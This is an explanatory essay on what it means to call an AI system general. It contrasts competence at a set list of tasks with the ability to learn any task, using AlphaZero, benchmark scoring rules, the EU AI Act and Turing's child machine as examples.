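# What it means to call an AI system general: doing a set list of tasks or being able to learn any task

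## What is being called general, and in what sense

In artificial intelligence, a general system can do many kinds of work, while a narrow system does one kind. Several large AI companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people use the word "general" in different senses. Some call a system general because it already performs a long list of tasks. Others mean that engineers could train it to do almost anything, or that it can apply what it has learned to tasks that were not in its training.

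Researchers disagree about whether AlphaZero, a game-playing program DeepMind announced in 2017, is general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented it as general-purpose because one procedure reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise describes it as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. But *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from DeepMind, by then called Google DeepMind, classified AlphaZero as "Superhuman Narrow AI".

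Silver and colleagues were describing what the procedure could learn, and Morris and colleagues were describing what the finished program does. Both are right, because in the 2017 paper Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that plays chess was never trained on Go.

### Terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a stated input, a stated output and a way to tell success from failure, such as winning a game of chess from the opening position. An *environment* is the setting in which a system acts and which responds to its actions. For AlphaZero, this is the board, the rules and an opponent. A system's *repertoire* is the set of tasks it can perform without further training, which for the copy of AlphaZero trained on chess is only chess.

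*Training* is the adjustment of a system, by means of data or experience, so that it gets better at something. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that makes the adjustments, and the *trained system* is what comes out at the end. AlphaZero keeps these two unusually far apart. At its centre is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers θ, which takes in a board position and returns a set of move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of how the game will end. To choose a move, the program simulates continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has so far tried little. The search then yields its own, better-informed move probabilities **π**. The learning algorithm begins with random θ, has the program play against itself, scores each finished game z as −1, 0 or +1, and changes θ so as to reduce

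l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network mispredicts the result, the second grows when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third penalizes large values of θ. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, which enters only through the rules and the way the engineers encode the board and the moves. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games, though they scaled one source of random exploration to the number of legal moves. For each game, they started the network from random numbers and trained it for 700,000 steps. In matches of 100 games, the chess copy lost none to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the shogi copy lost eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program.

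The quantity l is an example of a *training objective*, meaning a quantity that training pushes up or down. A *main goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is what it pursues because it helps achieve the main goal. A chess player whose main goal is to win may adopt the capture of the enemy queen as a subgoal, then drop it when a quick checkmate appears. We cannot tell from the fact that training reduced l whether the trained program has a main goal, or which one.

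On the *repertoire reading*, a system is general if its repertoire covers a wide set of tasks specified beforehand. On the *learnability reading*, it is general if people can train it, or it can train itself, to do any task in some very wide class. AlphaZero is clearly not general on the repertoire reading. On the learnability reading, it does well among two-player board games, but that class is much narrower than "any task". It also shows no *transfer* between the games, which would mean succeeding at a new task by reusing what it learned on others. The shogi copy started from random numbers and used nothing the chess copy had learned.

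The phrase "people can train it, or it can train itself" obscures a further disagreement. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel characterised narrow AI as typically needing some human reprogramming or reconfiguration when the context changes a little. AlphaZero only partly fits this description, because people had to supply the rules of shogi and start a new training run but did not have to rewrite the algorithm.

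Confusion about what "general" means is common in the research literature. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. One is the contrast between being able to learn "any task" through training and being able to perform many predefined tasks. It also cites an earlier finding that most papers leave the word undefined even when their argument depends on it.

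### Breadth, level and universality

George Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes a system's *breadth*, the range of tasks it can do, from its *level*, how well it does them. People often confuse the two. His example of a superhuman but narrow system is a pocket calculator, which multiplies faster and more reliably than any person and can do almost nothing else. He describes the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a text, as barely articulate but general.

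Breadth and performance are distinct, but nobody can measure breadth without first fixing a level of performance. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold of performance. If T is a set of tasks and q(t) is the system's score on task t, then its breadth at threshold k is the number of tasks in T for which q(t) ≥ k. Raising k never increases that number. For example, Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code about as well as a typical skilled adult, but handled most other tasks only at around the level of an unskilled one. The chatbots were therefore broad at the lower threshold but rather narrow at the higher one. A claim that a system is general depends on the choice of k and of T, which the person making the claim often leaves unstated.

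Breadth also comes in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed a scale of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticized Morris and colleagues for offering only two categories, narrow and general, and their own five levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

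The ordinary English word "general" is also ambiguous. In *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to a neuroscientist who doubts that AGI is a coherent idea, Steven Byrnes separates "general as in not specific" from "general as in universal". He illustrates the first with the remark that in general Boston has nice weather, and the second with a general proof of a theorem. The remark about Boston is still true after a week of rain, but a single counterexample disproves a theorem. Similarly, one task that a system can't do refutes the claim that it is general in the universal sense, but shows very little about whether it is general in the weaker sense. Byrnes wants "general" in AGI to have the weaker sense, which is more useful because nothing we know of is general in the stronger one.

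### A grid for the definitions

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, classify definitions of general AI on a grid with two independent axes. The first is whether a system must *do* tasks out of the box or only be able to *learn* them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. "Anything important" includes useful work that no person can do, which the last scope excludes. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define importance; they mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria and leave the choice to others. They also considered a third axis, for subjective experience, but set it aside because it is not falsifiable.

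Several well-known definitions can be placed on the grid by their wording. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is a definition based on doing, with important human tasks as its scope. Murray Shanahan's 2015 book *The Technological Singularity* requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter equated intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment a computer could simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer their own target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which describes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and can also learn useful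 tasks outside the human range.

| | Anything | Anything important | Anything humans can do | Anything important that humans can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learn** | Hassabis, on the human brain | Goldfeder and colleagues | Shanahan | |
| **Do** | Legg and Hutter | | Hendrycks and colleagues; Hassabis, on AGI | OpenAI charter |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has applied one sense of general to AI and the other to people. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his description of AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. In December 2025 he defended the generality of people against Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, whom he accused of confusing general with universal intelligence. He argued then that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The two standards are very different, since a newborn child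 may meet the second but certainly does not meet the first.

Some placements are rough. Legg and Hutter's wording is about achieving goals, so it belongs in the bottom row, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment can achieve little until it learns how that environment works. Morris and colleagues raise a problem with the column for "anything humans can do" when they ask "which people?". No individual can do everything that some human somewhere can do, so if "humans" is read collectively, nobody who has ever lived fits the cell for doing anything humans can do.

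### How the word came into use

The ambiguity is older than the term AGI. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver, a program that treated solving a problem as turning one expression into another using permitted rules. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), John McCarthy explained that the program fell short of its name because problems in general don't take that form, and because most of the knowledge people use to solve them is hard to express as rules for transforming expressions. He still credited it as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from any particular subject matter.

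McCarthy, a founder of the field, titled his 1971 Turing Award lecture *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*. In a draft, he observed that much research went into programs for particular activities such as chess, and called for a "general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". A few lines later he praised Alan Turing for proposing a child-program that would reach adult intelligence by learning from experience and from what people told it. The draft thus described both a system that can do any task and one that can learn, but McCarthy did not remark on the difference. He never published the lecture. By 1986 he was describing the lack of generality largely in terms of how hard it was to change a program. A small addition to the idea behind a program often forced a complete rewrite, he wrote, and nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that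 any program could draw on.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud was writing about the arms race, so he defined the term practically, as systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle.

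The phrase did not catch on until others arrived at it independently. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives 2005 as the year the book appeared, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He also called "general" a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, but kept it because some systems are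 still more general than others. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, was therefore using "general" in Byrnes's weaker sense.

People have since moved away from using "AGI" to mean breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many now use it to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

### Five test cases

Five systems separate the readings well, because each is strong in one respect and weak in another.

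A calculator does its few tasks very well but cannot learn new ones. Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as narrow and not AI. Defining "general" in a way that included calculators would confuse how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it can do.

Saying that AlphaZero is or isn't general means little unless the speaker specifies whether they mean the learning algorithm or one of its trained copies.

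The next kind of system is a collection of specialist programs, such as one that translates, one that plays chess, one that predicts the shapes of proteins and a few hundred more, with a dispatcher that passes each request to the right one. Its builders can keep adding programs, but none can do anything outside its own speciality. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, presented a world of such AI services as a model of flexible, general intelligence. Byrnes would call a system AGI if it relied on other programs in this way, provided it could also find or build new ones when needed. Asked to predict a protein's shape, a system as general as a competent person would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for the purpose, or, if AlphaFold did not exist, start reading textbooks and try to invent it. In his view, a fixed collection falls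 short because its builders have to supply any missing specialist.

A large language model has a single training objective, predicting text, but can do a very wide range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas thinks the early ones were already general because they did things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early proponent of AGI, doesn't call today's models general because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. Both could be right, since Bach is objecting to how the models learn and Agüera y Arcas is describing what they can do.

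The last case is an adult human, the standard of comparison in half of the grid's columns. Any one adult can do a fairly modest range of tasks. Most people cannot fly an aircraft, read an X-ray or speak Hungarian. Many could learn to, but no amount of practice would let them hunt by echolocation as a bat does. Most writers had humans in mind as their example when they began to call intelligence general, so a definition that excludes humans needs a good reason. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all.

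## Generality as competence at a set list of tasks

Judging whether an AI system is general by a set list of tasks requires choosing which tasks to include, how much each one counts, what score is a pass, and how to combine the results. Changing any one of these choices can change whether the system qualifies as general.

In symbols, the list is t₁, …, tₙ, the weights w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1, and q(tᵢ) is again the system's score on task tᵢ, here from 0 to 100%. The simplest way to combine the scores is the weighted mean, Σ wᵢ q(tᵢ). People who want a pass mark k can instead add up the weights of the tasks on which q(tᵢ) ≥ k. The weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, is stricter because a single zero makes the overall score zero. Under any of these rules, people must also choose the overall score at which a system counts as general.

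Suppose system A scores 100% on six of ten tasks and 0% on the other four, while system B scores 60% on each of the ten. If the tasks are weighted equally, the two systems compare as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks passed at 50% | 6 | 10 |
| Tasks passed at 80% | 6 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 60% |

A and B are equally general by the mean. B is broader if the pass mark is 50%, A is broader if it is 80%, and A has no generality by the geometric mean. Changing the task weights also changes the comparison. Doubling the weight of the six tasks that A can do raises its mean to 75%, and doubling the weight of the other four instead lowers it to 43%. B's mean stays at 60% either way.

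No rule is right for every purpose. If the scores are rates of success, A is the better choice for anyone who needs one of its six tasks done reliably, because B fails at every task four times in ten. In a project that needs all ten tasks in a row, A never finishes, and B finishes about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰, if its failures are independent). The rules agree about a system that scores 100% on every task but disagree about how general lower-scoring systems are, and the arguments about real systems are about these lower-scoring ones.

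### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks are paid work, and the pass mark is human performance. The Charter doesn't specify how to measure "most", which could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. A system that beat people at every desk job but could do no physical work might qualify by one of these measures and not by another. Morris and colleagues note that the wording could include physical work, though they think OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

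They also point out that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as making art or responding to someone's feelings, have no clear price. They would still count a system's ability to do valuable work that the law or public opinion keeps it from doing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could ever finish the test, because the list of valuable work keeps growing. The list can also shrink, because work that a system makes very cheap loses economic value, which leaves less reason to include it.

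Earnings alone are an even worse guide to a system's breadth. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues note that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and spoke of giving people "truly general AI", but defined neither term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) described the document as more focused on the present than the Charter. The 2018 wording is therefore still the company's most exact definition of AGI.

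### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues replaced the single pass mark with five levels. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for writing in English is literate adults who are fluent in English. A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not required.

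This settles how well a system must perform on each task, but Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open because they thought people from many organisations and disciplines should help draw it up. They also declined to say what share of the list a system has to pass. In one place they write that a majority would do for practical purposes, and a few lines later that the share will probably be very high, though short of 100%. A system that passed 55% of the tasks at the Competent level would be a Competent AGI by the first standard and fall well short by the second.

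Morris and colleagues' list would include *metacognitive* tasks, which require a system to monitor or manage its own thinking, such as learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and abilities related to understanding what other people think. They argue that learning must be included because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. This brings part of the learnability reading into a definition based on performance. An examiner could give the system the rules of an unfamiliar card game and an hour to practise, then score its play like any other task. But if learning is only one item among hundreds, a system could fail it and still pass most of the list. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality but leave open whether such tasks should be compulsory.

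They want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for making generality an explicit scale and for grading autonomy separately, whereas the Charter includes autonomy in the definition. But it notes that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks, so whoever maintains them can revise them at will, even when a decision depends on the result.

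*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. For each faculty, testers would give the AI and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues single out systems that beat the median person on all ten faculties, which amounts to judging a system by its weakest faculty. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty would fail at some real tasks that most people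 can do.

They also use a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whether or not they have a particular skill. This makes the standard much lower for a task such as chess, because the median adult plays much worse than the median chess player. "Better than half of people" therefore means different things in two frameworks from the same company. The newer framework is mainly a plan for now, because Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

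### A battery of psychological tests

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote out such a list, basing its structure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as remembering a story, into broad ones, such as memory. They derived ten domains from it and gave each a weight of 10%. A system's score is the sum across domains, and they count 100% as AGI. They describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can test a system using the best tests available and judge the results.

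The standard is one well-educated adult, so a system does not need the combined skills of every expert. The list also includes learning, under long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling tomorrow what a user mentioned today. GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI language models from 2023 and 2025, both scored zero on this part. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this weakness by giving the model a very long record of recent text, which works for a while but fails on tasks that take days or weeks.

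Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that cannot retain anything lacks something essential, yet each failure loses the same ten points. He would base the weights on both how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and how much other abilities depend on it. The table below applies his illustrative set of weights to the published scores. Each score is a percentage of the points available in that domain.

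| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Weight in Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 14% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 8% |
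| Speed | 30 | 30 | 6% |
| **Total, equal weights** | **27** | **57** | |
| **Total, Reynolds's weights** | **30** | **64** | |

Reynolds's weights raise both scores. He complained that equal weighting was too lenient on a system with no lasting memory, but his own weights cut memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5 loses fewer points for lacking it. Changing the weights can't solve this problem as long as the score is a weighted mean, because strength in one domain still makes up for having no ability in another. He also proposes separate tests of whether a system's abilities last, such as checking days later whether it still knows what it was taught, and these address his complaint more directly.

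Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the combining rule instead. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. He gives GPT-5's starting score as 58%, but its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean rounds to 0%. He recommends averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

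The 16% is misleading because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with 10⁻⁶. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4%. His final figure of 24% also depends on this choice, though less heavily. He supports the 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on a hard set of reasoning puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

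Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Readers can then apply any rule to the scores and see differences between system A and system B that the total doesn't show.

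### Counting domains

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure generality by how many kinds of task, or domains, a system can handle. Their scale runs from G.0, for a system that can do nothing, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game. A G.2 system masters a family of related tasks, such as board games, and a G.3 system works across domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic. A G.4 system covers most human cognitive domains. They grade the complexity of an agent's goals on a separate scale.

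They rated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program and a forerunner of AlphaZero, at G.1, and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 and a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both got G.3, even though Claude could also operate a computer. The scale has so few levels that it hides a lot of progress. It also has no numerical threshold for "mastery", and the ratings depend on where one domain ends and the next begins. Waymo's car gets G.2 because they treat driving as several tasks, but someone who regarded driving as one skill would give it G.1.

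The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. The Act does not list the tasks or set a standard for performing them. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

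Neither condition measures breadth directly, so the guidelines allow exceptions based on the range of tasks a model can do. A model that only transcribes speech produces text and might have taken enough computation to train, but it is not general-purpose because its range of tasks is narrow. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had legal duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, including documentation and a copyright policy. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these duties.

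### The case for measuring performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop asking how intelligent a model is and measure how widely and reliably it performs. They find three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: *generality*, that systems should do well at many tasks; *stability*, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters; and *realism*, that success comes from a real inner property called intelligence. They think only generality is needed, and define it as a model's expected score, E[f(t)], where f(t) is its score on a task t drawn at random from a probability distribution Q over tasks. This is the weighted mean again, with each task's probability as its weight.

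The main attraction of defining generality by a set list of tasks is that people can measure performance without first agreeing on what intelligence is, which psychologists and neuroscientists have not done. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many treat as a test of intelligence, with their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. People did not reliably prefer the models that did better on the puzzles, and those models were not reliably better at practical work such as extracting names from a text.

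This is a good reason not to treat skill at one kind of puzzle as general competence, but it is weaker evidence against an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which many different capabilities rose with the amount of computation used in training, as one might expect if the capabilities had something in common.

Dhar and colleagues defend only part of the repertoire reading, since they reject fixed lists. They imagine an engineer who prepares a robot for handball and badminton, only to see it fail at polo, while the robot of a rival who aimed at generality succeeds at all three. But the rival had all three sports in mind from the start. The example shows that a list can be too short, which a longer list would fix.

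They also argue that an average is not enough, for the reason that systems A and B illustrate: two systems can have the same mean and behave very differently. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty h and plotting a system's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty. If h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at, the spread S is given by

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and they define a measure of generality as Γ = 1/S. A system that solves the easy tasks and then stops cleanly has a small spread and a high Γ, while one with scattered successes has a low Γ.

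Γ is useful for describing how predictable a system's failures are, but it does not measure how many tasks the system can do. Under this formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a Γ of about 3.5. If that limit rises to difficulty 4, Γ falls to about 0.43, even though the system can now do more tasks.

### Is the list arbitrary?

One objection to all these definitions is that somebody has to choose the tasks, and a different choice would give a different answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise this objection about economic value, saying that people dispute whether it should come first among the goals of AI research. The psychological batteries have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same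 psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total, so a system with perfect marks in every intellectual domain but no ability to sense or move would score 0.5 out of 1. Smaller choices are just as debatable. In the Hendrycks battery, drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse counts for 1% of the total, the same as planning.

Defenders can reply that a list need not come from one person's taste. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from a century of research on human abilities, which nobody did to make a particular AI look good. That protects the list from one kind of bias. But the research studies differences between people, so it reveals little about abilities that nearly everyone has equally, even if they are very hard for machines. Burnell and colleagues partly correct for this by including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

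Sampling helps with the objection that the list of tasks never ends, because examiners can test some of the tasks, just as pollsters interview only some of a country's people. If examiners could draw 400 tasks at random from a very large population, the share that a system passed would usually be within about five percentage points of the share it would pass in the whole population. They would still have to specify the population. Dhar and colleagues have the same problem, since someone has to choose Q.

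The objection is right that no list is neutral, so a claim that a system is general should always name its list, such as office work or the abilities of an educated adult. But not every conclusion depends on the choice. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains of the Hendrycks battery, so no weighting of the domains could put GPT-4 ahead. The weighting can, however, affect whether GPT-5's 57% was enough to call it general.

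### How many tasks are there?

People who agree on what to test may still disagree about how many tasks it contains, and the count can change a system's score even when the system stays the same. Suppose system A's four failures are all translations between different pairs of languages. If an examiner merges them into one task called "translation", the list has seven tasks and A's mean rises from 60% to 86%. If another examiner splits them into eight language pairs, A's mean falls to 43%.

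In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and then faced opponents with a different style. Ngo had human players in mind, though the opponents in the published matches were other programs, such as Stockfish. We can count playing itself and playing others as one task, or as two, in which case AlphaZero succeeded at a task it had never practised. Ngo observed that the two cases are very similar either way. If we define a task by its stated input, output and test of success, whether they are one task or two depends on whether the task's description mentions the opponent.

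Examiners can solve part of the problem by setting the weights first. They can then divide a task's weight among its parts if they split it, or add the weights of tasks they merge. As long as the merged score is the weighted average of its parts, the overall mean does not change. Examiners then have to decide how much each area of work should count rather than how many tasks there are, and people can at least argue about that openly.

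This repair does not work for the other combining rules, as the Hendrycks battery shows. The battery has separate domains for storing and retrieving long-term memories, but Reynolds points out that the underlying theory has a single broad ability covering both. GPT-5 scored 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval. If we merge them into one domain with a score of 20% and a weight of 20%, its mean stays at 57%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to about 49%. Pass marks cause similar trouble, since a system can pass a merged domain despite failing one part completely if it does well enough on the other. Anyone who uses a rule that penalizes weak spots therefore has to justify the boundaries between domains, and Fourati adopts those of Hendrycks and colleagues unchanged.

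### The lookup table

The last objection is that even if the list is accepted, passing it proves little. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A similar machine that stored an answer to every question an examiner could ask would get full marks on any finite test of this kind.

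A lookup table could pass the tests even if learning were added to the list. If it stored a response for every possible history of a test, including the lessons, its answers would change after a lesson exactly as a learner's would. In practice, the table would be too large to build. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, a table of all 100-word conversations would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

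Since Block's machine is possible in principle, a defender of the repertoire reading should, to be consistent, call it general. Morris and colleagues' first principle is to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of what goes on inside it, and Block's table could do everything on the list. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour. Someone can agree with him that the table has no intelligence and still call its repertoire broad, just as a printed multiplication table and a calculator can give the same answers by different means.

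Smaller lookup tables are a practical problem, because a model that has seen a test's questions during training may repeat memorised answers, and developers have an incentive to let this happen. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's broader point, made in 2019, that enough training data can give a system skill at a task without any general ability to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues tell examiners to reword their questions or write similar new ones, and say that passing a particular set of questions does not prove that a system can do the task they represent. A system that could do the task would keep most of its score on new questions, while one that had only memorised the old ones would do badly. Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private and an independent body to check both the tests and the results.

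## Generality as the ability to learn any task

Turing (1950) thought a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would have taken about fifty years to fill it. He proposed instead to write a much smaller program that imitated a child's mind, and then educate it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

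Turing divided the problem of imitating an adult mind into two parts, writing a child program and educating it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. Experimenters would teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. This would resemble evolution but be faster, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it. Rewards and punishments would do some of the teaching, but they carry very little information, so he also wanted teachers to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. Before its education, such a machine could do almost nothing, so it could be called general only because of what it could learn to do.

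In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called for general-purpose "educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. To measure progress he proposed an "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, which scores machines by the fraction of ordinary jobs they can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The test doesn't measure the ability to learn, because a system that could learn every job on the list but had not yet learned any would score zero.

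### Who or what does the learning

A learning machine seems paradoxical because a machine follows fixed rules, yet learning is supposed to change them. Turing answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules that learning changes are only provisional. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In present terms, the learning algorithm stays the same and the trained system changes. A claim that an AI system can learn any task may be about either one. There are at least four ways to divide the work of learning.

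In *retraining*, developers run the same learning algorithm from scratch for each task and get a new system each time. In *fine-tuning*, they take a trained system and adjust it with data from the new task. In *learning in use*, the system learns a task from instructions, examples or experience while someone is using it. For example, a user might show a language model five sentences in an invented code and ask it to decode a sixth. In *self-directed learning*, the system detects that it lacks an ability and acquires it, either by running its own training or by finding or building a tool.

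| | What people supply | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | The task, data or a simulator, and a full training run | A separate system for each task |
| **Fine-tuning** | Data for the new task and a shorter training run | An altered copy of the old system |
| **Learning in use** | Instructions, examples or feedback | The same system doing a new task, perhaps only for that session |
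| **Self-directed learning** | A goal | The same system with new training or a new tool |

People do less of the work in each row than in the row above. Self-directed learning includes using specialised programs as tools. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) expected general programs to do this, as people do, and Byrnes gives the example of a system that downloads AlphaFold.

AlphaZero is an example of a system that is retrained for each game. Silver and colleagues made its algorithm more general than that of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by removing features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero's algorithm allowed only for wins and losses, but chess and shogi also have draws. Its training also turned each position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which would make no sense in chess, where pawns only move forwards. Without these features, AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo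 Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 at Go.

People still had to supply the rules of each game and encode its board for the algorithm. Its search uses the rules to work out the position after each move it tries. A chess position goes into the network as a stack of 119 grids of numbers, a shogi position as 362 and a Go position as 17. Training took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The algorithm could not learn a task such as translating a letter, which has no rules to simulate and no final score.

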